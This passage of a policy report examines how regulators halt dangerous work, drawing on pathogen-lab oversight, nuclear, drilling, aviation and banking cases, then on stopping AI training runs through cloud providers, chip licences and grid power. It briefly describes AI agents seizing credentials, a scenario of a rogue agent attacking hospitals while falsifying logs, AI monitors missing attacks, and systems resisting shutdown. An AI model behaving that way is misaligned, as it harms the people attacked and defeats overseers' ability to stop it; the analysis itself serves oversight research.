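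The evidence on conflicts of interest is strong for Pirbright and much weaker for CDC. Callaghan did not doubt the integrity of Defra's officials, but found that Defra had a "compelling interest" in keeping the institute open. He also found that Defra had given its inspectors too little money and training. Either problem could explain why nobody followed up the letters about the drains, and we cannot tell from the inquiries whether one or both did. Defra might also have prevented the outbreak by paying for new pipes, without any order to stop work.

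The clearest sign of favouritism at CDC is uneven punishment. GAO found that the programme had referred various laboratories to the inspector general for failing to kill pathogens completely, but made no referral over two such incidents in 2014 at laboratories of its own parent department. The missing referrals suggest leniency, but they do not show that CDC delayed a halt to protect itself, because a referral can lead only to a fine or a warning letter. The programme has also acted against CDC's own laboratories. It had referred them for violations six times since 2003, according to The Verge Today's *Cdc labs repeatedly violated bioterror pathogen safety guidelines*, and it once suspended work connected with one of CDC's lead scientists.

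Only Pirbright supports the idea that a power can be too drastic to use. Callaghan describes withdrawal of the licence as Defra's only sanction. Defra was worried about safety at the institute, but it renewed the licence for less than the normal five years instead of withdrawing it. According to Anderson, however, ministers could also suspend a licence, and a court could impose a fine of up to £5,000. But local councils were responsible for prosecutions, and Callaghan doubted that they would ever have the expertise. He knew of no prosecution for breaking the terms of such a licence. The American programme had more options and used them at Texas A&M, where its first order covered only the most worrying work.

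Secrecy about sanctions can be ruled out as a cause, since none of the four cases shows that it delayed a halt. It does make the programme hard for outsiders to judge. The programme does not publish where registered laboratories are or the details of their violations, mainly for security reasons, and CDC would not even confirm that its own laboratories had been referred for violations until USA Today won an appeal. But CDC published a report on its anthrax accident in July 2014. Dugway's shipments continued despite that public warning, and its very similar fault came to light ten months later.

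The Texas A&M case does show the value of another kind of open records. Documents from the university exposed the infection, and without them CDC might never have heard of it.

### Halts that worked

The clearest success was in 2019, when inspectors found faults at the Army institute and CDC suspended it before anyone was known to have been harmed. Another came at Pirbright, only three months after the outbreak.

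The environment secretary renewed Merial's licence on 6 November 2007, on condition that the drains were improved and that Merial and the institute agreed how to share information. On 19 November a faulty valve released live virus into the drains again. The improved drains contained the virus, and the government suspended Merial's licence the next day.

The new drains, rather than the suspension, prevented a second outbreak, because the suspension came after the leak. But the suspension gave the government a chance to correct its own mistake. The licence required Merial and the institute to agree how to share information, and the minister had allowed a restart without making sure they had done so. They had not, and the institute did not know that Merial had started production again. The second time, the minister refused to reinstate the licence until the agreement was in place, which took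 until 25 February 2008.

In this case the person who had approved the work stopped it within two weeks, which is evidence that approvers can reverse themselves. But a leak of live virus at the site of a recent national emergency made his original decision hard to defend, and a less dramatic warning might not have led him to stop the work.

### What GAO found about independence

GAO's 2017 audit found that the American programme did not fully meet any of five requirements for good oversight. One requirement was that an overseer should be separate from the organisations it oversees, but both agencies that run the programme also own laboratories it must inspect.

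The agencies had tried to reduce this conflict of interest. In 2003, CDC moved its half of the programme to an office with no registered laboratories. Under a 2012 agreement, the agriculture side was to lead inspections of CDC's laboratories, and in March 2015 CDC agreed to lead inspections of the Department of Agriculture's. Later that year, the agriculture side still led at least three inspections of its own department's laboratories. Officials told GAO they had overlooked the change.

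The two halves are also very unequal. In August 2017 CDC had 51 inspector positions and the agriculture side had 11. A rule that each agency inspects the other works poorly if one needs the other's experts. When the agriculture side inspected a CDC laboratory, CDC's inspectors still took part because they knew more about human diseases.

Programme officials defended the arrangement, saying that their inspectors could consult government scientists about unfamiliar equipment and that CDC's emergency staff had helped them respond quickly to the anthrax shipments in 2015. A separate agency would have to hire or borrow such staff.

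GAO also reported that one of ten suspensions or revocations between 2003 and 2016 involved a federal laboratory. This is poor evidence that the programme favoured government laboratories. Federal laboratories are a small share of those registered, so one or two in ten would be normal, and the count seems to conflict with the programme's own annual reports.

No federal laboratory had ever paid a fine, because the inspector general's office had decided not to fine them. It argued that the money would only move from one part of the government to another and that corrective action plans worked better. Regulators therefore have to rely mainly on the threat of a halt to make federal laboratories comply.

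The agencies have since acted on all 11 of GAO's recommendations. A procedure adopted in December 2017 requires staff to confirm, before and after each inspection, that neither agency is leading an inspection of its own laboratories. An outside review in March 2019 made eight more recommendations. By September 2020 the programme had begun carrying them out and was planning regular reviews by an independent board. It had also started choosing inspections based partly on each laboratory's past violations.

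GAO closed its recommendations because the agencies had made the changes, which doesn't show that accidents became rarer or halts faster. The Army institute's suspension, four months after the outside review, shows that the programme would stop an important federal laboratory. But the programme had suspended federal laboratories before the reforms, and it does not own the Army's institute. A better test would be whether it halts work at one of CDC's own laboratories after a serious fault.

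### What Britain changed after Pirbright

Britain went further and took inspection away from the department that had a conflict of interest. Callaghan recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already oversaw work with human pathogens, also handle inspection and enforcement for animal pathogens. HSE took over in April 2008. The UK government also refused to let work with live animal viruses resume across the rest of the institute's site until HSE had inspected the buildings and procedures.

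Defra continued to issue the licences, so Britain came close to separating the power to approve work from the power to stop it. Callaghan's main aim, however, was to separate the regulator from its interest in the laboratory. The US Congress had done something similar for nuclear power in 1974, when it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission because the previous agency both promoted and regulated the industry. The new commission could still both license reactors and order them to shut down, so Congress had removed the conflict without dividing the powers.

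HSE brought expertise as well as independence. Its specialist biological inspectors came from industry, universities and government and were trained in biosafety and enforcement, whereas Defra's had largely learned on the job. HSE's unit cost about £1.5 million in 2006–07. The move was risky because HSE's inspectors knew more about protecting people than livestock. MPs warned in the Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills' *Sixth Report* that HSE would need extra money and veterinary expertise, and would have to work with Defra to get that expertise.

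The early evidence is encouraging but limited. When GAO studied the British system in 2017, HSE officials and laboratory representatives both praised HSE's independence. HSE owned none of the laboratories it oversaw. It could also define its own budget and staffing needs, which Defra's small inspection team could not. But officials have a reason to praise their own agency, and laboratories may like a regulator for reasons that have little to do with safety.

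A test of the reform would compare leaks, serious findings and the time taken to stop dangerous work before and after 2008. Serious escapes were already rare before the reform (Callaghan mentions only one earlier suspected escape from Pirbright, in 1960), so several years without one under HSE would prove little. The reform changed the inspectors' independence, expertise and resources together. If British laboratories did become safer, it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from separating the roles of regulator and customer and how much from hiring inspectors who could judge whether a drain was likely to leak.

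## How far do the lessons of pathogen labs carry over to AI?

The select agent programme shows that a government can license research before anyone has a product to sell, and can stop it when inspectors find serious faults. An AI regulator could copy both powers, but the grounds for using them would be harder to copy, because the programme works from a list of known hazards, while nobody may know what a frontier model can do until it is partly trained. We also can't tell from the programme's record whether a separate body with the power to halt work would do better, so evidence on that question has to come from other industries.

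### A favourable verdict on licensing research

*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, examines what AI regulators could learn from the programme. It draws on audits, regulations, academic papers and interviews with three former CDC officials who had worked on the programme. One of them had since taken a senior post at a laboratory that the programme inspects.

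They conclude that the programme has probably made the country safer. Before it began, no national rules governed the use of these pathogens. By 2016, when about 300 organisations were registered, the programme had suspended or revoked about ten registrations. All three interviewees thought that registration worked. The programme also blocked particular experiments. Between January 2014 and December 2021, CDC received 113 requests for possible restricted experiments. It refused eight of the 20 that met the definition. The programme's annual reports show more refusals, presumably because they include the Department of Agriculture's decisions.

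The refusals are the better evidence, because each concerns a specific experiment that somebody wanted to do. The programme issued ten suspensions and revocations in 14 years, or roughly one for every 400 laboratory-years, but that rate is weak evidence of how carelessly laboratories would have behaved without the programme. The interviewees had all worked for the regulator. One recalled that every maximum-containment laboratory she knew to have serious problems had lost its registration, but the programme has revoked so few registrations that she may have been thinking of suspensions.

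Licensing can also delay or deter research. The interviewee at the laboratory had a colleague who expected to wait a year for registration, and a former inspector thought the paperwork put most researchers off working with select agents. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found the published evidence on lost research contradictory. A year's wait would be a heavier burden in AI, where it could last longer than several training runs.

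The study recommends a similar licence for developing the riskiest AI models, though it acknowledges that AI experts already favoured some of its lessons. It doesn't consider giving the power to stop work to a different body, so it supports requiring a licence for research but provides no evidence for or against such a split.

They also point out that the programme grew out of terrorist incidents, and suggest that strict rules on AI development might likewise have to wait for a "warning shot". The Hugging Face attack was arguably one, but the accord that followed in the United States was voluntary.

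### What a fixed list misses

The programme's list covers more than 80 pathogens and toxins already known to be dangerous. Apart from a few restricted experiments, the programme does not deal with pathogens that somebody might engineer to be more dangerous. Anderson-Samways and Acharya regard these as the largest biological danger, and all three interviewees agreed that the programme handled such risks poorly.

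Governments could instead regulate pathogens by their predicted properties. In 2010 a committee of the US National Research Council considered whether an organism's genetic sequence could be used to predict how harmful it would be. It concluded that predictions certain enough for regulation were decades away, and possibly more than a century. Harm depends not only on the genes but also on the host, the surroundings and whether a treatment is available. The committee suggested a more modest step, a database that would put a "yellow flag" on sequences that could contribute to a threat.

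Anderson-Samways and Acharya see the same difficulty in AI, because new capabilities can appear suddenly as models grow. Their version of the yellow flag would call for extra caution with runs that are unprecedented in size or use unusual data or training methods. Where nobody can assess the risk well enough, they suggest slowing or pausing development until assessment methods improve. By the committee's estimate, a similar rule in biology could have stopped work for a century. A pause on these grounds would need a restart condition that developers could meet.

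An AI developer can test a checkpoint halfway through a training run, whereas a virologist can't test a virus before it is made. This makes the power to stop work more valuable, relative to the power to approve it, in AI than in pathogen research. But a halt is harder to justify in AI, because there is no list, set in advance, of capabilities considered too dangerous.

Several reviews have urged the programme to judge risks case by case, but little has changed. One interviewee thought that managers at CDC and in the laboratories feared they lacked the expertise to do this. CDC officials also worried about liability. If an accident happens when there is a checklist, they can say the laboratory should have followed it, but if they assessed the risk themselves, they can be blamed for the mistake. An official judging a half-trained model would have the same worry and would probably prefer triggers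 that require little judgement.

Canada combines the two approaches. Laboratories there need a licence for a wide range of work with human pathogens, and research laboratories must submit a plan for managing the risks, including those from engineered organisms. Canada applies stricter rules to the most sensitive listed agents, but they account for only 0.2% of the work it regulates. Britain requires a risk assessment before anyone genetically modifies a pathogen, though its rules seem to leave out other ways of making one more dangerous, such as passing it repeatedly through animals. An AI law modelled on Canada's could list a few findings that always require a halt, such as a model escaping its test environment, and let officials order a halt in other cases based on the evidence.

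A published checklist is also easy to prepare for. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite a survey of about 2,250 violations at American laboratories, in which unannounced inspections found more of the high-risk ones. AI developers could even train a model on the test questions. Anderson-Samways and Acharya would therefore keep some tests secret and change them often. That would make the results more reliable, but a developer would find it hard to contest a halt order based on a test it had never seen.

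### Four more differences between the fields

| | Pathogen laboratories | Frontier AI | Effect on a stop power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number overseen | 230 organisations in 2024 | A handful of companies | Faults are easier to spot, but orders are harder to make |
| What a halt must secure | Physical samples | Weights that people can copy | Harder to contain the hazard, but cheaper to pause |
| Source of money | Often public grants | Mostly private capital | Harder |
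| Cost of a halt | One laboratory's time | Possibly a company's lead over its rivals | Harder, especially for long halts |

With so few developers, a regulator could keep a permanent team at each one, whereas the select agent programme inspects the average laboratory less than once a year. But the regulator would get little practice at ordering halts. From 2003 to 2016, the programme issued roughly one suspension or revocation for every 400 laboratory-years. At that rate, six developers would experience one about every 67 years. The events of 2026 suggest that frontier developers would give a regulator cause to act much more often. Even so, each order would draw national attention and have few precedents to support it, and the regulator would need the company's cooperation again the next month.

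A suspended laboratory can lock its samples away, and inspectors can check that it has done so. Growing more of a pathogen takes a laboratory and some skill, but anyone who obtains a model's weights has a perfect copy, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Halting the run therefore doesn't contain the model, though few people have the tens of thousands of specialised chips needed to continue a frontier run elsewhere. A halt also disrupts the work less, because a checkpoint keeps indefinitely, while a suspended laboratory may have to abandon an experiment on living animals.

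The White House could pause dozens of pathogen projects by withholding grants. Frontier developers don't depend on such grants, so a government would need a law to halt a training run, like the one behind the select agent programme, which applies regardless of who funds the work. Investors are unlikely to help halt one. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that private investors have bet on speed, and that much of their money is already in data centres and long contracts that nobody can undo.

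Because AI companies are privately funded, their regulator would avoid the conflict of interest that Defra had at Pirbright, where it paid for the work it inspected. But Rosenbacke and colleagues note that governments rely on AI companies for their own operations and for tax revenue. Private salaries also make it harder to recruit inspectors. Most of the select agent programme's inspectors have advanced degrees in relevant subjects, although one interviewee complained that some came straight from university and started after five days' training. Anderson-Samways and Acharya doubt that a government could recruit AI specialists as easily.

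The race between developers is probably the most important difference. A suspended university laboratory loses time and perhaps some grants, but the public is no less safe if another university publishes first. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a developer that stops alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. If a more careless company overtakes it, the halt could even increase the danger. An inspector at a pathogen laboratory never has to consider this risk, but an AI developer could cite it to oppose every halt order.

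That objection is stronger the longer the halt lasts. A developer three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose about an eighth of its lead in an 11-day pause like OpenAI's in September. It would lose its whole lead in a halt like the one at the Army's institute at Fort Detrick, where no select-agent work resumed for about four months. The objection is also weaker when the reason for the halt is a specific failure, because a broken test environment needs repair however much progress a rival makes.

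### Five industries that divided or joined the powers

Clinical trials come closest to having one body that approves the work and another that watches for reasons to stop it. In the United States, an ethics committee called an institutional review board must approve a trial before it begins. Many large trials also have a data monitoring committee, a group of independent experts who see the results for each treatment while the company and the doctors do not. It advises the company whether to continue. The split is incomplete, because the review board can also suspend its approval. In December 2006 a data monitoring committee found that 82 patients taking Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other half of the trial. Pfizer stopped at once, although it had reportedly spent about $800 million on the drug. The committee could only advise, but it had evidence nobody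 else had seen, and Pfizer knew that the Food and Drug Administration could halt the trial if it carried on. Embedded evaluators at AI companies have no regulator with that power to back them up.

In 1974 Congress moved nuclear regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission, which also promoted nuclear power, to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but kept the licensing and shutdown powers together. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the presidential commission that investigated found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived in the new agency. Changing the agency's legal duties had evidently not been enough to change how its staff thought. But in 1987 the agency ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. This is some evidence that a regulator that holds both powers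 and has no duty to promote the industry will use its shutdown power, though the old commission had licensed Peach Bottom's reactors.

Offshore drilling is the most recent case, because the US government has just reversed its decision to split up the regulator. Until 2010 one agency, the Minerals Management Service, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue, issued permits and enforced the safety rules. In April that year an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and caused the largest oil spill in American history. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling blamed the blowout on mistakes by the companies, but found that demand for revenue and industry pressure for faster permits had pushed the agency to put drilling ahead of safety. The Interior Department divided the agency into separate bodies for leasing, safety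 and revenue. The commission thought this an improvement but wanted the safety agency to be more independent and better protected from pressure to produce oil. Carrigan argues in *Reform in Real Time* that the break-up did little to change how the staff worked together. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that the safety bureau, more than four years after it opened, was still investigating accidents under procedures from before the disaster and had no criteria for choosing between warnings and fines. It had issued new procedures by 2018. The reform mainly separated safety from revenue and leasing. The safety bureau also issued the permits to drill individual wells, so one body could both approve drilling and stop it.

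On 10 July 2026 the interior secretary merged the leasing and safety bureaus again, leaving revenue collection separate. In the order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the Interior Department argues that the companies' failures, not the old agency's structure, had caused the disaster, and that two bureaus meant duplicate managers and computer systems. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that people who had investigated the old system warned that the merger could harm safety oversight. If safety does get worse, it will be hard to know why, because both bureaus had already lost scores of staff, according to *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026). The case shows how fragile such a split can be, since one interior secretary had separated the bureaus by order and another could reunite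 them the same way. Congressional attention had also faded. Carrigan counts 13 hearings that dealt with offshore regulation in 2010 and three in 2012. A body that must still be able to halt AI training after public attention has moved on would be safer if Congress created it by statute.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and can ground them, but it let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. The aircraft's flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. After the first, in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault, but it let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash happened on 10 March 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day, the European Union the day after that, and the United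 States on 13 March. The foreign regulators had relied heavily on the American approval, so they had fewer of their own judgements to reverse. They also had no domestic manufacturer to protect in this case, which could also explain why they acted first. The order is therefore consistent with the argument for a separate stopping body but doesn't prove it. An AI regulator that relied on a developer's own tests to approve a run would have a similar reason to doubt later bad news.

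The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, licensed the bank Credit Suisse and could withdraw its licence. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that FINMA raised concerns for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Closing such a large bank could have set off the panic that FINMA was supposed to prevent, and FINMA could not impose fines as a lesser penalty. A separate body with the same choice would probably have hesitated too, so dividing the powers would not have solved this problem. FINMA itself said afterwards that it needed stronger tools. Pausing a training run for a few days is far milder than closing a bank, so an overseer should find it easier to do. But an overseer that could only order a developer to stop all training indefinitely would be in much the same position as FINMA.

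## Would an order to halt be carried out in time?

A frontier developer that obeys an order to halt a training run can probably stop it within minutes or hours. The export-control order of June 2026 gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. The company objected but complied. Because it could not sort its users by nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone, which went much further than officials had asked. Although the order concerned access rather than training, the case suggests how quickly a company can act even when it objects.

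Halting a run against the developer's will would take longer. Officials would have to work through the companies that own the buildings, the chips or the power supply, and probably a court.

### From the order to an idle cluster

| Step | If the developer cooperates | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Find the run | It identifies the job and the site | Officials need records from cloud providers, data-centre operators or chip sellers |
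| Reach the people in control | Its on-call engineers | The cloud provider or data-centre operator, perhaps under a court order |
| Save a checkpoint | Its engineers save one | Work since the last save may be lost |
| Stop the jobs | Its engineers cancel them | The cloud provider suspends the account, the operator shuts down the machines or, as a last resort, the grid operator cuts the power |
| Confirm the halt | An inspector checks its records | An inspector needs access to the site |
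| Prevent a restart elsewhere | It secures the weights | Other cloud providers and data centres must refuse the work, including some abroad |

A frontier run is hard to hide because few sites have enough chips for one. But a developer may have many jobs on the same cluster, and a narrowly worded order might not cover a job it starts the next day under another name. A dispute between Apple and the games company Epic illustrates the risk. A US court ordered Apple to let apps link to outside ways of paying. Apple allowed the links, then charged commission on purchases made through them and showed users a warning screen designed to put them off. The judge held Apple in contempt, but the Supreme Court has agreed to consider whether a company can be in contempt for breaching only the spirit of an order.

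Next, the order has to reach somebody who can cancel the jobs. OpenAI's August 2026 rule gives its own responders 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the company eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would not depend on anyone answering a page. An outside body could use the same arrangements if the developer gave it a direct line to the on-call engineers. Without one, its order might go to the company's lawyers first and be delayed by a few hours.

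Engineers may want to save a checkpoint before they stop the run. This is reasonable if it takes a few minutes, but it is a poor reason to delay an urgent halt. Losing ten minutes of work by 100,000 chips would cost about $33,000 if each chip rents for $2 an hour.

Stopping the jobs is simple in pre-training. Reinforcement learning takes more care, because the model may have started programs on other machines or obtained passwords and access keys, as OpenAI's agents did in the summer. Somebody has to shut those programs down and cancel the keys. Axios describes a commercial product, Agent Kill Switch from Salesforce's MuleSoft, that can halt one request, one agent or a whole company account and then block the credentials the agent needs. It is made for business software, but a developer could build something similar for training.

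A very abrupt stop can also damage a data centre. *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* (Malik, 2026) reports that rapid swings in demand are wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems. Sites that generate their own electricity are especially sensitive. *Dark Gigawatts* (Occam Edge) cites a study by the equipment maker Vertiv in which the load on such generators could safely change by only about 1% a second. Even at that rate, engineers could shut down a cluster from full power in under two minutes, so protecting the equipment does not justify a long delay.

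Confirming that a run has stopped is harder. A utility can see a building's power use fall, but it won't see a drop if the chips have switched to other work. The developer's own monitoring may not be reliable enough either. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitors on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, they missed half of the attacks in all ten tests and caught only eight every time. An inspector would therefore need to see records of what each machine was doing.

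Courts and agencies have often relied on a company's word that it has obeyed an order. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo company, to delete the face-recognition models it had built from pictures collected without proper consent. The company had 90 days to delete much of the material and had to confirm each deletion in a sworn statement. Perez points out that outsiders can't easily verify such a statement, because a company can copy a model's weights quickly and further training can make the copy hard to recognise. He thinks an agency that supervises a company continuously could check more than a court that issues a single order.

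Copies of the checkpoint make it difficult to prevent a restart. A cloud provider would probably notice a customer who suddenly wanted enough chips to resume pre-training, but might not notice one who only wanted enough to run the checkpoint.

If the developer refuses to stop, a court can act quickly once it knows whom to order. American judges have issued emergency orders against botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. But Perez notes that investigators first had to detect the threat and find the machines they could use to disrupt it, and that the harm could continue in the meantime.

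### Brown University's study of cutting the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines whether US authorities could stop an AI system by cutting off its electricity. It covers models in use, not models in training. In its scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems and utilities, and starts extracting payments. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent or its hardware, and the firm doesn't notice the attacks because its logs are false.

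Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. They reason that officials facing a threat to civilisation might quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

One proposed sequence of six responses ends with cutting the power. First, the developer or the firm using the model monitors it. Next, they or the cloud provider disconnect it from the network and revoke its credentials. The developer can then shut down the model, or the data-centre operator can shut down the facility. If none of this works, the government could try to make internet companies cut the site's connections, and finally have the utility or grid operator cut its electricity. To cut the connections, the government would have to reach many private companies, and a single missed route could leave the agent online.

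Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including the difficulty of locating the machines, backup power on the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. They see the courts as the realistic route if private companies won't act voluntarily, and the grid as "at best a weak backstop". Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the rules for the power grid don't provide for disconnecting an industrial site suddenly and urgently. A court might eventually order a disconnection, but the AI agent could copy itself elsewhere first.

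The evidence on backup power supports this pessimism. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on their own supply. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages* reports that a substation fire in the summer of 2025 left data centres in Loudoun County, in northern Virginia, a leading region for data centres, on backup power for several days. According to ZURB's *the grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*, data centres drawing 3.1 gigawatts switched to backup within about 30 seconds after a power line near Washington failed, and lights flickered from Virginia to Chicago. A grid operator would therefore have its own reasons to hesitate before suddenly disconnecting a very large site.

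The federal government uses its emergency powers over electricity to keep the grid working. In 2026 the Energy Department began allowing grid operators to tell large users to switch to their own backup generators during heat waves, according to Spotlight PA (2026). This frees electricity for other customers while the computers keep running.

Some data centres hardly use the grid at all. *Buying Time, Burning Gas* (Fowlie, 2026) cites a count of about 2 gigawatts of off-grid generation powering American data centres, with another 90 gigawatts announced or planned. Many of these plans may fail. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for one 2.5-gigawatt campus, which could delay it for years. But if even a tenth of the planned capacity is built, off-grid supply will be more than five times what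 it is now. To stop work at such a site, officials would have to go to its operator or fuel supplier.

A training run would be easier to find than the agent in the Brown scenario, because it needs a much larger site. Developers may also install less backup power for training than for services that customers rely on, since training can resume from a checkpoint. But the legal obstacles would be much the same, because the electricity rules don't treat training as a special case either.

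One remedy would be to settle, before a data centre opens, whether officials may cut its power, so that nobody has to establish this during an emergency. The AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* proposes that cities include in their energy approvals a right to reduce or cut a data centre's power in an emergency. The institute has heat waves and household supply in mind, but a similar clause could cover an order to halt AI training and require the operator to turn off its own generators too.

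### Chips, cloud providers and compute monitoring

Controls built into the chips could stop a run without anyone having to find the data centre. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed an AI chip that would work only with a valid licence. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include such licences in a plan for a worldwide "pause button". They would also limit how much computation chips could perform, keep a registry of chips and check buyers' identities. One of them is affiliated with PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, but they acknowledge that some of these mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready.

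| Route | How it would stop a run | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed chips | The chips stop working when their licence expires | Early versions, which need protection against sophisticated tampering |
| Cloud provider | The provider suspends the developer's account | Providers can cut customers off, but American AI laws don't require them to halt a run |
| Compute monitoring | It reveals a run above a threshold, which somebody else must then stop | The EU requires developers to report large runs; a worldwide chip registry is only a proposal |
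| Grid power | The utility or grid operator disconnects the site | The physical means, but no fast legal route in the United States |

A chip licence would halt work unless it was renewed, so officials wouldn't need the developer's help. The delay would depend on how long each licence lasted. If licences lasted a week and a regulator decided not to renew one, the run would continue for an average of three and a half days and at most seven. Daily licences would cut the longest wait to 24 hours, but a fault in the licensing system could then stop every developer's chips within a day. Axios notes that countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to build the control into all of them. Chips already sold without it would presumably keep working.

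Chip licences would also tend to give one body the power both to approve a run and to halt it, because whoever renews a licence can halt the run by refusing. Separating these powers would require a second body that could cancel licences the first had granted.

Cloud providers could act much sooner, since they already control their customers' accounts. But a provider that cut off a developer without a court order would take a legal risk. LinkedIn blocked a company that was copying its pages and spent more than five years in the resulting dispute, which it won through its contract terms and a settlement. A cloud contract that named a halt order as grounds for suspension would reduce that risk, but it would not help with developers that train in their own data centres.

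Monitoring has to be nearly continuous to catch a run in time. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention two thresholds that often appear in regulatory proposals, one for clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second and one for runs that use 10^25 operations in total. A cluster of 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would meet the cluster threshold. It would reach the run threshold in about 28 hours at full speed, or nearly three days at 40% of full speed. A regulator that read usage reports once a month would usually learn of such a run after it had passed the threshold. Regulators also need to revise the run threshold regularly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation.

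### What stopped 241 harmful systems

Perez also examined how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of harms and near harms. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400 by what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez resolved their disagreements by rules he had set beforehand and decided the hard cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

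The system was not stopped in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or about 80%. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. In the other 241 incidents, private organisations such as developers halted the system 76 times, government agencies 58 times, courts 41 times, and platforms and cloud providers 34 times. Technical cut-offs built into the system stopped it only 32 times.

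In 340 of the 972 incidents where the system was not stopped, someone had the means to stop it and did not use them. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. The balance was very different for autonomous systems.

| Kind of system | Share of incidents with a stop | Cases where authority was missing | Cases where technology was missing |
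|---|---|---|---|
| Not autonomous | 18% | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 23% | 34 | 25 |
| Pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision | 32% | 5 | 30 |

For autonomous systems, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. But 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots, which can injure someone before any official could intervene. Only six involved software agents, too few to say much about the kind of system frontier developers now train. Some systems may also resist being stopped, though Perez found only two such cases in the whole set.

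The classifications are uncertain. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. He also rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, mostly difficult ones, and changed the classifications of five.

The finding that authority was usually missing depends heavily on how Perez classified deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms. He counted them as legal gaps, although he acknowledges that reliably screening such content is not technically feasible. Of the 506 legal gaps, 236 involved harm from false or damaging information. In the extreme case where all 236 were counted as technical gaps instead, authority would be missing in only 270 of the 632 cases, and technology would become the more common problem.

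The database also contains only reported incidents. A stop that quietly prevented harm would seldom appear in it, so the 80% figure probably overstates how often attempts at stopping fail.

All of this concerns deployed systems. Training runs differ because a developer can nearly always stop its own run, since the software that starts the jobs can also cancel them. If a dangerous run continued, it would more likely be because nobody had recognised the danger or because nobody outside the company had the authority to intervene. That fits Perez's results for most deployed systems better than his results for autonomous ones, but his data cannot be used to test this.

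### What a pause costs

The cost of idle chips is the number of chips multiplied by the hourly price per chip and the length of the pause in hours. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle costs $4.8 million a day. Each extra dollar in the hourly price adds $2.4 million a day.

| Length of halt | Cost at $2 per chip-hour | Cost at $4 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours | $0.4 million | $0.8 million |
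| 11 days, like OpenAI's pause in September | $53 million | $106 million |
| Six weeks, the minimum for Anthropic's delay in November | $202 million | $403 million |

These are large sums, but lost time could easily cost a leading developer far more. If a six-week delay took 1% off Anthropic's valuation of roughly $2 trillion, shareholders would lose about $20 billion, or 100 times the cost of the idle chips at $2 an hour. A drop of only 0.01% would equal the cost of the chips. Developers' spending also suggests they value time highly. Fowlie observes that AI companies pay a premium to generate their own electricity rather than wait for a grid connection.

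Fines may therefore fail to enforce a long halt. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow penalties of up to $20 million a day, about four times the daily cost of the idle chips at $2 per chip per hour. Even if the bill covered training, a developer that valued lost time at more than about $15 million a day would save money by paying the fine and continuing the run. In the example above, lost time costs more than $470 million a day. The threat of a court order against the company's executives or its cloud provider would probably be more effective.

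A developer would lose less from a halt that also bound its rivals, because it would not fall behind them. It could also use its chips to serve customers while training is halted, as Lifland and colleagues suggest, and recover some of the money. Inspectors would then have to establish what thousands of busy machines were doing, which is harder than recognising an idle cluster.

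## How can a wrongful halt be prevented, appealed and lifted?

A body with the power to stop training runs would probably stop more safe runs than dangerous ones, even if it was good at its job. With the error rates assumed earlier for a second body, about four halts in five would be mistakes. That many mistakes may be worth accepting if dangerous runs do enough harm, but developers would need a quick way to get a mistaken halt lifted.

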